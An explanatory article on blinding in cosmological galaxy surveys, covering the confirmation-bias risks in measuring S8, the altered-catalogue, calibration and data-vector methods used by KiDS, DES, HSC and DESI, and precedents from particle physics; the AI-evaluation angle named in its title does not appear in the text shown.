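# Blind analysis of cosmological parameters in galaxy surveys, and what it would mean for AI evaluations

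## What galaxy surveys measure and how an analyst can steer the result

In a blind analysis, researchers cannot see the answer until they have settled how to obtain it. Large galaxy surveys use this method to protect their cosmological results from confirmation bias, the tendency to accept a result that matches expectation and to keep questioning one that does not. A survey team photographs millions of galaxies and infers from them a handful of numbers that describe the universe as a whole. The team hides or alters those numbers while it is still making choices that could change them, which cosmologists call blinding. It reveals the true result, or unblinds, after agreed tests have passed. The Dark Energy Survey (DES), which imaged about an eighth of the sky from Chile between 2013 and 2019, works this way, as does the Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS).

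### The standard model and its numbers

Cosmologists describe the universe with a model called LambdaCDM, which uses general relativity as its theory of gravity. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's contents as about 5% ordinary matter, 25% cold dark matter (CDM) and 70% dark energy. Cold dark matter moves slowly and interacts through gravity and little else. Lambda is the cosmological constant, the simplest candidate for dark energy, and its density stays the same as space expands. The basic model has six free parameters, which determine every other number in it.

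Omega_m is the density of matter as a fraction of the critical density, the density at which space is flat. Sigma8 measures how clumpy that matter is, roughly by how much the density varies between spheres some 37 million light years in radius. S8 combines the two, as sigma8 times the square root of (Omega_m / 0.3), and is what a survey measures best. Gravity bends light, so matter in front of a distant galaxy slightly distorts its image. The distortion grows with both the amount of matter and its clumpiness, so more matter spread more evenly can produce much the same signal as less matter in denser clumps. The Hubble constant, H0, is the present expansion rate of the universe, in kilometres per second per megaparsec.

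The cosmic microwave background (CMB), light emitted when the universe was about 380,000 years old, provides separate estimates of these numbers. Cosmologists fit LambdaCDM to the pattern of slightly hotter and colder patches in that light, then run the model forward over more than 13 billion years. The growth of the early unevenness under gravity gives a prediction for S8 today, and the expansion history gives one for H0. Both predictions depend on the model being right throughout that time. A galaxy survey measures S8 in the late universe, so if its result disagrees with the prediction, either one of the measurements contains an error or LambdaCDM is wrong somewhere. Cosmologists call such a disagreement a tension and state it in standard deviations (sigma). For DES's six-year data, the tension in S8 is 2.6 sigma.

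So every analyst on a survey knows beforehand which answer would surprise no one. In *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways to treat earlier results. A team may accept them as true and include them in its prior, the probability it assigns to each parameter value before looking at its own data. If the team wants to test them instead, they belong to what Muir and colleagues call its prejudice, which must not guide the analysis.

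### From images to parameters

In a talk on *Blinding multi-probe cosmological experiments*, Muir (2020) drew the analysis as a sequence from pixel values to galaxy catalogues to summary statistics to cosmological parameters. People make decisions at every stage.

The team first turns images into a catalogue. For lensing, it needs the shape of each galaxy, and the air and the telescope blur and stretch those shapes more than lensing does. Stars should appear as round points, so the team uses them to model the distortion and then corrects the galaxies for it. Kuijken, Heymans and colleagues (2015), in *Gravitational Lensing Analysis of the Kilo Degree Survey*, found that star images in the early KiDS data were typically about 5% out of round, whereas lensing by large-scale structure stretches a typical galaxy by around 1%. Each galaxy also has an unknown shape of its own, so the team can detect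 lensing only by averaging over very many galaxies, and a small leftover error common to all of them can swamp the signal. The analysts must also decide how to separate faint galaxies from stars, which patches of sky to mask, and how poor a measurement may be before they drop the galaxy. DES ended up using the shapes of 140 million "source" galaxies and the positions of 9 million "lens" galaxies.

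The team next estimates each galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of space. Nobody can take detailed spectra of 140 million galaxies, so surveys estimate redshifts from brightness in a few colour filters and calibrate the estimates against other data. The team then sorts the galaxies into redshift bins, groups at similar estimated distance. DES used four bins for the sources and six for the lenses. The calibration affects S8 because light from more distant sources passes more matter on its way to us and is more distorted. If the analysts think a source bin is nearer than it is, they will attribute the extra distortion to extra clumping and report too high an S8.

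The team computes two-point correlation functions from the catalogue, which measure how strongly the shapes or positions of galaxies are correlated at each angular separation. Cosmic shear correlates the shapes of source galaxies with each other, galaxy-galaxy lensing correlates the positions of lens galaxies with the shapes of sources behind them, and galaxy clustering correlates the positions of lenses with each other. The joint analysis of all three is called 3x2pt. The measured values together form the data vector. In the simulated DES analysis that Muir presented, the data vector had 457 entries, to which the team fitted 27 parameters. Twenty were nuisance parameters, which must be fitted but are not of interest themselves: nine for redshift errors, five for how galaxies trace matter, four for shape calibration and two for intrinsic alignment, which is explained below.

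Fitting means comparing the data vector with what the model predicts. Sanchez-Cid, Ferté and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, a companion paper on method, build the cosmic-shear prediction on this integral:

C_ij(ℓ) = ∫ dχ · q_i(χ) · q_j(χ) · P_m(k, z) / χ², with k = (ℓ + 1/2) / χ

Here i and j label two redshift bins, χ is distance, and a large ℓ means a small angle on the sky. P_m, the matter power spectrum, measures how strongly matter clumps at each physical scale k and redshift z, and its amplitude is proportional to sigma8 squared. q_i is the lensing efficiency of bin i. It is proportional to Omega_m and depends on how the bin's galaxies are distributed in distance, so an error in the redshift calibration affects it.

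Other decisions concern P_m. Black holes and exploding stars blow gas out of galaxies, an effect known as baryonic feedback, which changes the clumping at small separations by a poorly known amount. Teams usually respond with a scale cut, discarding all separations below a chosen angle. A larger minimum angle reduces contamination from feedback but discards more information, and a range of choices is defensible. Analysts also have to choose a model for intrinsic alignment, in which neighbouring galaxies can point the same way because the same surrounding matter pulled on them as they formed. The lensing measurement cannot directly separate this alignment from a distortion of the galaxies' light. Finally, analysts choose priors for both the nuisance and the cosmological parameters. When many parameters are poorly known, averaging over them can shift the reported value of S8 away from the best-fitting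 value, even on perfect simulated data. Sanchez-Cid and colleagues stress that pipeline checks need to allow for these projection effects.

Abbott and colleagues list eighteen supporting papers behind the six-year DES result, on subjects from the survey mask to the magnification of lens galaxies. A pipeline is frozen once the team has fixed all the data cuts, models and code. Until then, almost any of these choices can nudge S8 up or down, and a competent referee would often accept several of the options.

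### An honest way to reach the wrong answer

Suppose a survey measures S8 with an error bar of 0.02. The true value is 0.77, but everybody expects 0.83 from the CMB. The code contains four unnoticed mistakes. Two push the result down, by 0.03 and 0.02, and two push it up, by 0.04 and 0.01. They cancel, so the first run gives 0.77. The analyst thinks this is suspiciously low and starts looking for mistakes. She corrects the first and the result rises to 0.80. She corrects the second and it rises to 0.82, within one error bar of the expected value. Both corrections were valid and the answer now looks right, so she writes the paper with the two mistakes that push the result up still in the code.

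Her result depended on the order in which she found the mistakes. Four mistakes can be found in 24 orders, and she stops when her result is within an error bar of 0.83 or when she has found all four. In sixteen of the orders she reaches the true value, 0.77. In the other eight she stops early, at 0.81 or 0.82. She never ends below the true value, so the average over all 24 orders is 0.785. The excess of 0.015 comes entirely from her stopping rule.

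If someone had instead added a secret constant to every S8 value her code printed, she could not have known whether she was near 0.83. She would have needed another reason to stop looking for mistakes, such as agreement between separate parts of the data. She might still have missed some, but those would not have tended to push her result toward the expected value.

Physicists have long suspected that analysts' expectations influence their results. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, the standard review, point to four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 that agreed with one another but lay 17 km/s from the later value. A post-mortem they cite imagined an investigator who hunts for errors until his result comes close to the accepted one, and then stops. Klein and Roodman also compared past measurements of four particle properties,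 including the neutron lifetime, with the averages available at the time and with modern averages. They used chi-squared, the sum of squared differences in units of the error bars, which should come out near the number of measurements. The old measurements were closer to the averages of their day, with a chi-squared of 131 for 83 degrees of freedom, than to the modern averages, with 250 for about 82. Klein and Roodman do not claim this as proof. They hand-picked the four properties, and experimenters who share a flawed technique will agree with each other even without psychological bias.

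The choice of cuts can also bias the result. Often a range of cut values gives equally good sensitivity but different answers, so an analyst who can see the answer can pick the value that gives the result they prefer. Klein and Roodman give an example that starts with 2,500 events and applies ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of the events that reach it. If the analyst tunes each cut to keep just 1% more than it should in the region of interest, a false signal of about 3 sigma appears. Klein and Roodman add that a bias of that size is hard to produce by tuning alone, unless chance has already pushed the data in the same direction.

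Roodman (2003) states in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that a result's agreement with earlier ones contains no real information about whether the analysis behind it is correct. Physicists also cannot estimate the size of an experimenter's bias and add it to the error bar, as they do with an instrument's known faults, so they can only try to prevent it.

### From the hidden box to the hidden offset

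Physicists made blind measurements before the practice had a name. In the early 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle in the apparatus of about 340 degrees. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to that value and did not measure it exactly until he had finished the analysis. In the 1980s a group at Irvine tested Newton's law of gravity and had someone outside the collaboration keep the exact mass of one test weight secret from them. That person may be called the blind-setter, who makes the alteration and holds the key to it.

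Accounts differ on who brought blind analysis into particle physics. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) credits Luis Alvarez, who noticed how many corrections and choices of data lay behind one group's claim to have discovered free quarks. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks. Klein and Roodman place the modern beginning around 1990, at experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, whose results Arisaka and colleagues published in 1993. E791 looked for a kaon, a short-lived particle, decaying into a muon and an electron, which should not happen under the accepted theory. The team plotted every candidate event by its mass and its sideways momentum, where real decays of this kind would fall inside a small rectangle. They hid the rectangle, tuned all their cuts on the events outside it, and only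 then looked inside. They found no events there and reported an upper limit on how often the decay occurs.

Hiding a signal box works only if physicists know in advance where the signal would fall and can estimate the background there from data elsewhere. A sky survey meets neither condition. As Muir and colleagues explain, cosmological data do not divide into a signal region to hide and a control region for checks. Every source galaxy carries the lensing signal, and a change in sigma8 or Omega_m moves data points throughout the vector. Analysts must therefore check for faulty shapes and redshifts in the same galaxies they use to measure the parameters. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes another method, in which teams tune their analysis on a small part of the data and then leave that part out of the final result. This also fails for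 a sky survey, because the same cosmological parameters apply to the whole sky. A patch large enough to tune on would already give a rough value of S8, and the analysts would still know that value after leaving the patch out.

Cosmology borrowed a different method from precision measurement, in which the software adds a secret constant to the single number being measured. According to Muir and colleagues, Conley, Goldhaber and colleagues (2006) were the first to do this in cosmology, in *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae*. They had a new way of using exploding stars as distance markers and wanted to check the discovery, announced in 1998, that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They had a known answer to confirm and many data cuts to choose, so bias could have affected their choices.

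Their program fitted Omega_m and Omega_Lambda (the share of dark energy) and hid the result. It then shifted the brightness of every supernova by the amount that a hidden change in the two parameters would produce, fitted again, and displayed only the second result. The team chose the shift so that its main sample would appear to give Omega_m near 1 and Omega_Lambda near 1.1, far enough from earlier findings to make internal reviewers "psychologically confront the blindness scheme". The analysts could still see how far each supernova lay from the fitted curve and how much the answer moved when they dropped one. They argued that a blind should hide as little as possible, since people still need their judgement to find errors.

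When Conley and colleagues lifted the blind, their main fit gave an Omega_m of 1.26 and an Omega_Lambda of 2.20, whereas other evidence favoured 0.3 and 0.7. The error bars were wide, and the result agreed with a flat universe to within 1.7 sigma. With flatness imposed, Omega_m was 0.19 ± 0.06. A team that had seen the main fit's values during the analysis might well have kept adjusting its cuts, but this team published them. They advised others to estimate systematic errors before unblinding, because a team could otherwise explain away a surprising result by inflating those errors. They also recommended correcting any mistake found after unblinding and publishing the result with and without the correction.

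### What two decades of published values show

The most direct attempt to test whether cosmologists drift towards expected values is Croft and Dailey (2011), *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*. They searched the abstracts of five astronomy and physics journals from 1990 to 2010 and collected 637 measurements of twelve parameters. They took the true values to be those from seven years of data from WMAP, a NASA satellite that mapped the CMB, combined with some other measurements. For each published value, they computed its distance from the true value in units of its own error bar.

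Before 2000, the error bars were too small by a factor of about two on average. Over the whole period, 19% of the values missed by more than two error bars, compared with the 5% expected from a normal distribution. Later measurements did better, but a few were closer to the truth than their error bars predict. Of the 28 values of Omega_Lambda published since 2003, only two were more than one error bar from the truth, when about nine would be expected. If the 28 were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 450. One of the two was off by four error bars. Without it, the average squared miss, in units of the error bar, was 0.26, when correct error bars should give about 1.

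The timing is also suggestive. Before WMAP published its first results in 2003, estimates of sigma8 from galaxy clusters had scattered on both sides of the later value, and lensing estimates had tended towards 1. Afterwards, cluster values below about 0.8 stopped appearing and the lensing values came down.

Croft and Dailey acknowledge that none of this proves bias. They did not track which papers had used WMAP results as an input, and a paper that did so would naturally agree with WMAP. Some of the 28 values reused the same data, and only about eleven separate groups produced them, so the one-in-450 figure overstates the evidence by an unknown amount. Cautious authors may also have quoted error bars that were too wide. The search missed about 40% of published measurements, those that appeared only in the body of a paper, and the analysis assumed that LambdaCDM was correct. Croft and Dailey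 also expected an average miss of one error bar, but for a normal distribution it is 0.8, so averages a little under 1 are not suspicious. The count of two in 28 does not depend on that expectation, and it remains hard to explain without shared inputs, inflated errors or bias, though the data don't show how much each contributed. Croft and Dailey concluded that cosmologists should do more blind analyses as their collaborations grew. *Fifty years of primordial helium abundances* (2026) notes that quantitative studies of publication bias are still comparatively rare in astronomy.

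### Blinding and preregistration

Blinding serves a different purpose from preregistration, a practice familiar from medicine and psychology in which researchers write down their plan before they collect or examine the data. Klein and Roodman mention that leading medical journals require investigators to enter a clinical trial in a public registry before it begins. Registration commits investigators to a plan and, in effect, to publishing whatever they find, so they cannot repeat a trial until the drug works and report only the last attempt. It does not stop anyone from seeing results as they come in, so medical trials use a separate blind to prevent that.

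Blinding in a galaxy survey hides the result from analysts but lets them change the analysis as they go. Conley and colleagues give an example of why that matters. A faulty correction for the colour of distant supernovae would shift all those at a certain distance off the curve together. Their blinding method left such a pattern visible, so they could have fixed the cause, and even seen how far the fix moved Omega_Lambda, without learning whether it had moved closer to the value others had found. Under a registered plan, they would have had to keep the faulty correction or declare a departure from the plan. Survey data contain many surprises of this kind, and no team could list them all beforehand. But blinding alone doesn't stop a team from unblinding, disliking the result and never publishing it.

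Surveys settle part of the analysis plan early. Sanchez-Cid and colleagues chose and tested their scale cuts on synthetic data, where the right answer is known and no real result can influence the choice. Other choices have to wait until the analysts have worked with the actual galaxies, often for years. By the time of unblinding, the frozen pipeline binds the team much as a registered plan would, except that they wrote it after studying the data at length, though still without seeing the result.

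## Blinding by altering the galaxy catalogue

A survey can hide its result at any stage between the images and the parameters. KiDS does so early, by altering the catalogue, the table that lists every galaxy's measured shape and estimated redshift. The alteration affects anything computed from the table, including correlation functions, S8 and null tests (checks whose result should be zero whatever the cosmology). The analysts can therefore run the entire analysis as usual, without software to mask its output.

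### Four versions of every shape

Kuijken and colleagues designed the method for the first KiDS lensing papers in 2015. Other teams had already altered catalogues; in 2007, for example, Davis and colleagues analysed supernovae whose redshifts someone had stretched. But a team that works on a single altered data set has to repeat the analysis on the true data after unblinding. It then knows the result and can still make small adjustments, for instance to the angular scales it includes. Kuijken and colleagues avoided this by including the true data among the altered versions from the start.

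The team measured the shapes and passed the catalogue to a trusted colleague outside the collaboration, who acted as blind-setter. The colleague ran a program that wrote out a new catalogue with four sets of shapes, in an order unknown to anyone on the team. One set was true. In the other three, the program had changed each galaxy's ellipticity, a number that is 0 for a round image and grows as the image becomes more elongated. It used this formula:

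ε_A = ε · exp( k_A · [1 − (ε / ε_max)²]² )

Here ε is the measured ellipticity, ε_max is the largest ellipticity in the catalogue, and k_A is a secret number between −0.2 and 0.2 for set A. The true set has k_A = 0, so its shapes are unchanged. With k_A = 0.1, a nearly round galaxy becomes 10.5% more elongated, a galaxy at half the maximum becomes 5.8% more elongated, and the most elongated galaxy does not change. Multiplying every shape by a constant would have given each set a different largest ellipticity, which an analyst might have noticed.

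The effect on S8 is easier to see in the simpler case where someone multiplies every ellipticity by the same factor f. Cosmic shear analysts compute each correlation function by averaging products of two galaxies' ellipticities, so this multiplies the function by f². The predicted signal grows as sigma8 squared, so the fitted sigma8 is f times the true value. With f = 1.05, the correlation functions rise by 10.25%, and a sigma8 of 0.80 appears as 0.84. This is approximate because the signal grows faster than sigma8 squared at small separations, where gravity has amplified the clumps further. DES put a hidden factor of this kind, between 0.9 and 1.1, into the shapes described in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), though the calibration undid most of it.

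Kuijken and colleagues chose the limit of 0.2 so that the alteration would be large enough to hide whether KiDS agreed with Planck, the European satellite that mapped the CMB after WMAP. At the limit, it could move the amplitude of the matter power spectrum by about ten of Planck's error bars. The alteration also had to be small enough not to leave suspicious marks in the distribution of ellipticities or in how lensing grows with the distance of the sources.

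An analyst can divide one set of shapes by another to find the difference between their k values, but this does not identify the true set. If the four values are x, x + 0.05, x + 0.12 and x + 0.15, one of them must be zero, but any of the four could be. The blind-setter has to keep the values close together. If the largest and smallest differed by more than 0.2, neither could be the true one, since the other would break the limit. The team also agreed not to try to trace the alteration back by other means.

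The analysts then did everything four times, including the tests for instrumental faults, the corrections based on those tests and the estimate of the covariance, which describes how the errors in the data vector are related. A patch of sky could pass a test with one set of shapes and fail with another, and the team had to allow for this in the final analysis. Kuijken and colleagues accepted the fourfold increase in computing time, partly because repeating the work encouraged people to write scripts that ran from beginning to end without manual steps. Writing such a script requires specifying every choice, so it also helps a team freeze its pipeline.

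Several groups within KiDS used the same catalogue but finished at different times, so team members left the set number off their results. One group could then unblind without revealing the answer to the others. Before publication, each group sent its results to the blind-setter and received the key in return, which let the blind-setter confirm that the published results had not changed after the reveal. Kuijken and colleagues described this first round as a dry run. It covered less than 10% of the final survey area, and the errors were still so large that the blind had little effect on the early results.

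### Writing one paper with three answers

Starting with its next analysis, KiDS used three versions instead of four. Matthias Bartelmann, a cosmologist at Heidelberg, was the blind-setter for *KiDS-450* (2016) and told the team at the end which of the three catalogues was true. *KiDS-450 + 2dFLenS* (2017), which combined the lensing data with a survey of galaxy redshifts, describes the routine in more detail. The team made three copies of its measurements and covariance, picked the copy labelled "blind1" at random, and used it throughout testing. Once it had settled every decision, the team produced the core results from all three copies, then unblinded and learned that "blind2" was the true copy. It then produced the remaining results without making any decision that could have changed the core ones.

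In *KiDS-Legacy*, Wright, Stölzner and colleagues (2025) analysed the completed 1,347-square-degree survey in this way. The two false catalogues shifted S8 by up to 2 sigma in either direction. The true catalogue was equally likely to give the highest, middle or lowest value, so the team could not assume the middle value was the true one. They ran the final fits on all three catalogues, wrote up the results for each, and took the manuscript through internal review before unblinding. They wrote the discussion and conclusions only afterwards.

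A results section drafted like this contains three values of S8, and the authors can describe the method and the checks without knowing which value they will report. The discussion has to wait until after unblinding because it compares S8 with the CMB prediction, and an alteration of 2 sigma can turn agreement into a tension. Internal reviewers don't know the true value either, so they can criticise a scale cut or a model of galaxy alignment, but not because they dislike the answer. Wright and colleagues add that the blind made some faults in the shapes harder to diagnose.

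A team can use a given set of shapes for only one blind analysis of this kind. *KiDS+GAMA* (2017) combined the KiDS-450 shapes with galaxy positions after Bartelmann had revealed the true catalogue. Its authors wrote that they "still partly benefit" from the earlier blind, because nobody had changed the shapes since. The earlier blind protected the shapes from anyone's expectations, but not the choices specific to the new analysis, such as which angular scales to include.

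### Altering the redshifts instead

The next KiDS analysis faced the same problem, because it reused the galaxy shapes from KiDS-450 and the team already knew which were true. *KiDS+VIKING-450* (KV450; Hildebrandt, Köhlinger and colleagues, 2018) added near-infrared images from a partner survey, VIKING, to the existing optical data. Measuring brightness in nine colour filters instead of four gave much better redshift estimates. Since these redshifts were new, the team blinded itself to them instead of the shapes.

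The team calibrated each redshift bin with a sample of galaxies whose spectra other surveys had taken. It weighted these galaxies to resemble the bin's lensing galaxies in all nine filters, then used their redshifts to represent the whole bin. Altering the spectroscopic redshifts therefore shifts the redshifts estimated for the bins. The team sent the spectroscopic catalogue to Bartelmann, who returned it with three columns of redshifts, two of them false. To avoid unblinding by accident, the team deleted its own copy of the merged catalogue before his version arrived.

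One false column shifted the mean redshift by 0.015 in the lowest bin, rising to 0.04 in the highest, and the other shifted it by twice as much. The false columns placed the sources either too far away, which lowered S8, or too near, which raised it. Bartelmann chose the size of the shifts so that the highest and lowest of the three S8 values differed by about 1 sigma.

The shifts had to be consistent across bins because the fit includes a nuisance parameter for each bin's redshift error, with a prior centred on zero, which lets it move the bin slightly nearer or farther. If Bartelmann had moved only one bin, it would have been inconsistent with the other four, and the fit would have moved it back towards its true position, partly undoing the blind. He moved all five together, so they gave consistent but wrong values of S8, and there was no mismatch between bins for the fit to correct.

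This also tested the nuisance parameters. In the highest bin, the prior's width was only 0.011, so the larger shift of 0.08 was about seven times what the team considered a typical error, and the fit would still have accepted it. Hildebrandt and colleagues concluded that such parameters can reveal one or two faulty bins but not an error common to all of them. Real calibrations can differ by as much, since the mean redshifts fell by 0.04 to 0.09 when the team replaced the spectroscopic sample with a catalogue of redshifts estimated from 30 filters.

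Hildebrandt and colleagues checked their calibration with another method, which infers the redshifts of the lensing galaxies from how they cluster around galaxies with known redshifts. This method needs the true spectroscopic redshifts, so two co-authors applied Bartelmann's shifts to its output instead. Both knew the key and took no part in the cosmological fits.

The blind hid only S8. At one stage, all the versions the team looked at gave implausible values, with an Omega_m of about 0.15 and a sigma8 of about 1.1, which led the team to two errors in its code. S8 had looked normal throughout. Conley and colleagues had recommended hiding as little as possible for this reason.

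But a shift of 1 sigma is small when the dispute is over 2 or 3. Suppose an analyst expects an S8 of 0.83, and the three versions give 0.79, 0.83 and 0.87. A new cut that raises all three by 0.02 moves the lowest closer to 0.83 and the highest further away, and the analyst cannot know which version is true. If the versions give 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78, the same cut brings all three closer, so the analyst knows which way to push without knowing which is true. KV450 was like the second case. Its true catalogue gave an S8 of 0.737 with an error bar of about 0.04, so none of the versions can have been much above 0.78, while Planck's value is about 0.83. The final result stayed 2.3 sigma below Planck, which suggests that nobody pushed it upwards. But an analyst who hoped to confirm the low S8 of KiDS-450 could also have seen that all three versions were low.

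To save time, the team ran only its main analysis on all three versions and ran the other tests on one, chosen at random. That version turned out to be false, so they had to rerun those tests after unblinding. They had already frozen the pipeline by then, but the 2015 design had avoided this kind of repeat.

### Two levels of secrecy in the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey

The Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) survey uses a camera on the 8.2-metre Subaru telescope in Hawaii and sees fainter galaxies than DES or KiDS. Its blind changes the calibration and leaves the measured shapes alone. Dalal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results*, give the formula that turns a galaxy's ellipticity into an estimate of the lensing distortion:

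γ = [ e / (2R) − a · e_psf ] / (1 + m)

Here e is the measured ellipticity, R is how strongly an average galaxy's shape responds to a small distortion, and a · e_psf removes the remaining blur from the air and the telescope. The number m is the calibration, which the team obtains by measuring shapes in simulated images where it knows the true distortion. Raising m from 0 to 0.05 lowers every estimate by 4.8% and the correlation functions by 9.3%. An S8 of 0.78 would then drop by about 0.04, slightly more than the error bar of 0.03 in the third-year analysis.

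Giblin, Heymans and colleagues (2020), in *KiDS-1000 catalogue*, compare the blinds of the three surveys and describe HSC's as two-tiered. One alteration of m applies across the collaboration and another is specific to each analysis team, so that the teams can unblind at different times. At the collaboration level, each team receives three catalogues whose values of m differ in steps of 0.05, and only one is true. The team's own secret offset protects against comparison between teams. Without it, two teams with different false catalogues could compare files and identify the true one as the one they had in common.

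HSC needed this because several teams worked on the same galaxies at once. In the third-year analysis, one team measured cosmic shear with correlation functions, another measured it with power spectra (the same information sorted by angular frequency), and others carried out the 3x2pt analysis. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results*, report that the teams did not compare their cosmological results before unblinding. Otherwise, each team's result could have become the value the next team expected. The two cosmic shear teams did use common criteria for their analysis choices, which they applied to synthetic data. Dalal and colleagues made nearly all their figures while blind and changed only the numbers on the axes afterwards.

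### What happens when clustering joins the analysis

A blind that changes only the shapes, or only their calibration, leaves galaxy clustering unchanged. Whether this exposes the blind depends on galaxy bias, b, which is how much more strongly galaxies cluster than matter does. At large separations, and leaving out factors that don't matter here, cosmic shear is proportional to sigma8², galaxy-galaxy lensing to b · sigma8² and clustering to b² · sigma8². Suppose the true values are sigma8 = 0.80 and b = 2, and someone multiplies all the shapes by 1.05. Cosmic shear depends on the product of two shapes, so it rises by a factor of 1.05², while galaxy-galaxy lensing depends on only one and rises by a factor of 1.05.

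| Measurement | True signal | Signal after rescaling the shapes | Prediction for sigma8 = 0.84, b = 1.905 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic shear | 0.640 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Galaxy-galaxy lensing | 1.280 | 1.344 | 1.344 |
| Galaxy clustering | 2.560 | 2.560 | 2.560 |

A universe with a higher sigma8 and a lower bias b fits the altered data perfectly, so the unaltered clustering does not reveal the blinding as long as b is free in the fit.

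The blind fails once the analysts can learn sigma8 from clustering without guessing b. If they knew that b was 2, clustering would give them a sigma8 of 0.80, galaxy-galaxy lensing 0.82 and cosmic shear 0.84. They would see a contradiction, and might either waste months looking for its cause or work out which catalogue was altered. Analysts come close to knowing b when a survey takes spectra. Galaxies fall towards dense regions, and their motion adds to or subtracts from the redshift due to expansion. This squashes the pattern of clustering along the line of sight by an amount that depends on how fast the matter is clumping. The analysts can therefore measure the growth of clumps largely independently of the bias.

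*KiDS-450 + 2dFLenS* used clustering of this kind and left it identical in all three copies. In the false copies, the altered lensing and unaltered clustering therefore implied slightly different cosmologies. If the alteration had been large enough, an analyst could have identified the true copy by finding the one where lensing and clustering agreed best.

The clustering data may also be public already. For its analysis of 1,000 square degrees, KiDS combined its lensing with galaxy positions from BOSS, an earlier spectroscopic survey with published cosmological results. Giblin and colleagues explain that the team couldn't use a blind that shifts all the probes together, because they already knew the true BOSS answer. The galaxy shapes were new, so the team returned to using three catalogues with altered shapes. All their null tests led to the same conclusions in each catalogue.

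### Moving the galaxies in a spectroscopic survey

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, takes spectra of tens of millions of galaxies and quasars. It measures clustering in three dimensions and does not use galaxy shapes, so altering shapes would not hide the results. Two of its main results, the expansion history of the universe and the growth rate (the speed at which matter gathers into clumps), depend on redshifts. DESI's blind alters the redshift of each galaxy in the catalogue, a method that *Blind Observers of the Sky* (Brieden, Gil-Marín et al., 2020) proposed.

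DESI traces the expansion of the universe using a characteristic distance between galaxies. Sound waves in the hot early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 490 million light years apart than a little closer together or farther apart. Analysts convert redshifts to distances with an assumed reference cosmology and look for this separation in the map. If it appears too long or too short, the reference cosmology has the wrong expansion history.

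To hide the answer, a program converts each redshift to a distance using a secret cosmology, then converts the distance back to a redshift using the reference cosmology. Suppose the reference is LambdaCDM with an Omega_m of 0.3, and dark energy in the secret cosmology thins out slowly as space expands (an equation of state of −0.9 instead of −1). A galaxy at redshift 1 is 2% closer in the secret cosmology, so the program gives it the redshift that corresponds to that shorter distance in the reference cosmology, about 0.973. If the reference cosmology were correct, analysts using the altered catalogue would find the ruler 2% too short across the line of sight and 2.5% too short along it. They cannot tell how much of any mismatch the program introduced.

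The growth rate needs a separate shift. The program estimates from the map how far gravity has carried each galaxy from its starting point, then moves the galaxy slightly along the line of sight, in proportion to that displacement. The clustering pattern then looks more or less squashed than it is, as if matter were gathering at a different rate. Clustering therefore changes together with the hidden cosmology, which rescaling galaxy shapes cannot achieve. The program does not change each galaxy's position on the sky, so analysts can still check whether the number of galaxies varies with dust or with the density of nearby stars.

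Andrade and colleagues (2024) validated the method for DESI's 2024 analysis. They tested it on simulated catalogues and on the real data, which was already blinded, by adding a second layer of blinding. The method changed the measured clustering in a controlled way, and after unblinding, analysts did not need to revise the choices they had made on blinded data.

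## Blinding by shifting the data vector or the final parameters

Rescaling galaxy shapes in the catalogue can imitate a change in sigma8, but the DES team also wanted to hide w, the equation of state of dark energy, in its main analysis (w is −1 for a cosmological constant). Muir and colleagues could not find a change to the catalogue that kept the combined lensing and clustering data valid. A team in this position can apply the blind later, either to the data vector that goes into the fit or to the parameters that come out of it.

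### A secret offset on the answer

The simplest blind adds a secret constant to each parameter before the fitting program prints a number or draws a plot. The team unblinds by subtracting the constant, without repeating the fit. Groups that measure the Hubble constant use such offsets. DES also blinded the parameters in its first-year 3x2pt analysis. According to Muir, the team either added an unknown offset or hid the numbers on the axes of its plots.

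Muir and colleagues consider this protection too weak. The program computes the true answer every time it runs, so an analyst can easily see it, by accident or on purpose, with a script that omits the blinding step. The data vector is also left unblinded. Suppose one of its entries is proportional to S8 squared, the true S8 is 0.78 and the CMB predicts 0.83. An analyst who plots the CMB prediction over the measurements, perhaps only to check the shape of the curve, will see that entry 12% below the prediction. She then knows that the survey favours a low S8, whatever offset the program adds to the fit. Someone who has worked with correlation functions for years may be able to tell without plotting the prediction.

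### What a blind has to do

Muir and colleagues set out three requirements for a better method. The first is that a blind must conceal the result, so it must be able to move the answer into or out of the range that the analysts expect. The analysts should believe that this may have happened without knowing whether it has. This can't be made a strict numerical rule, because nobody can measure a team's prejudices exactly. The blinded answer must also stay within the range that the priors allow, since analysts would recognize a sigma8 of 3 as false.

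A blind must also preserve the team's ability to find errors. Hiding a real fault would do as much harm as making sound data look faulty, so a null test should give zero on the blinded data if and only if it gives zero on the true data. More generally, the model should fit the blinded and true data about equally well.

Finally, a blind must be feasible. The team should be able to apply and lift it without much work, but not lift it by accident. If the team alters the data earlier in the pipeline, an analyst must repeat more steps to recover the true results, but it becomes harder to keep several kinds of measurement consistent. Muir and colleagues think that blinding the images themselves is probably impossible, unless the team replaces them with simulations.

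### Moving the whole data vector

Their method changes the data vector, which lies between the catalogue and the parameters. Ideally, the blind-setter would replace the measured vector with the one that the survey would have measured in a slightly different universe. Let d(θ) be the model's prediction for parameters θ, and let Δ be a secret shift in those parameters. The exact change would be to add d(θ_true + Δ) − d(θ_true). Nobody knows θ_true, so Muir and colleagues put a reference value in its place, chosen near the middle of the plausible range:

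d_blind = d_measured + d(θ_ref + Δ) − d(θ_ref)

The team already has the code for d(θ) because the fit uses it. The added term is a fixed list of numbers that does not depend on the measurements, so adding it leaves the noise and any mistakes in the data unchanged.

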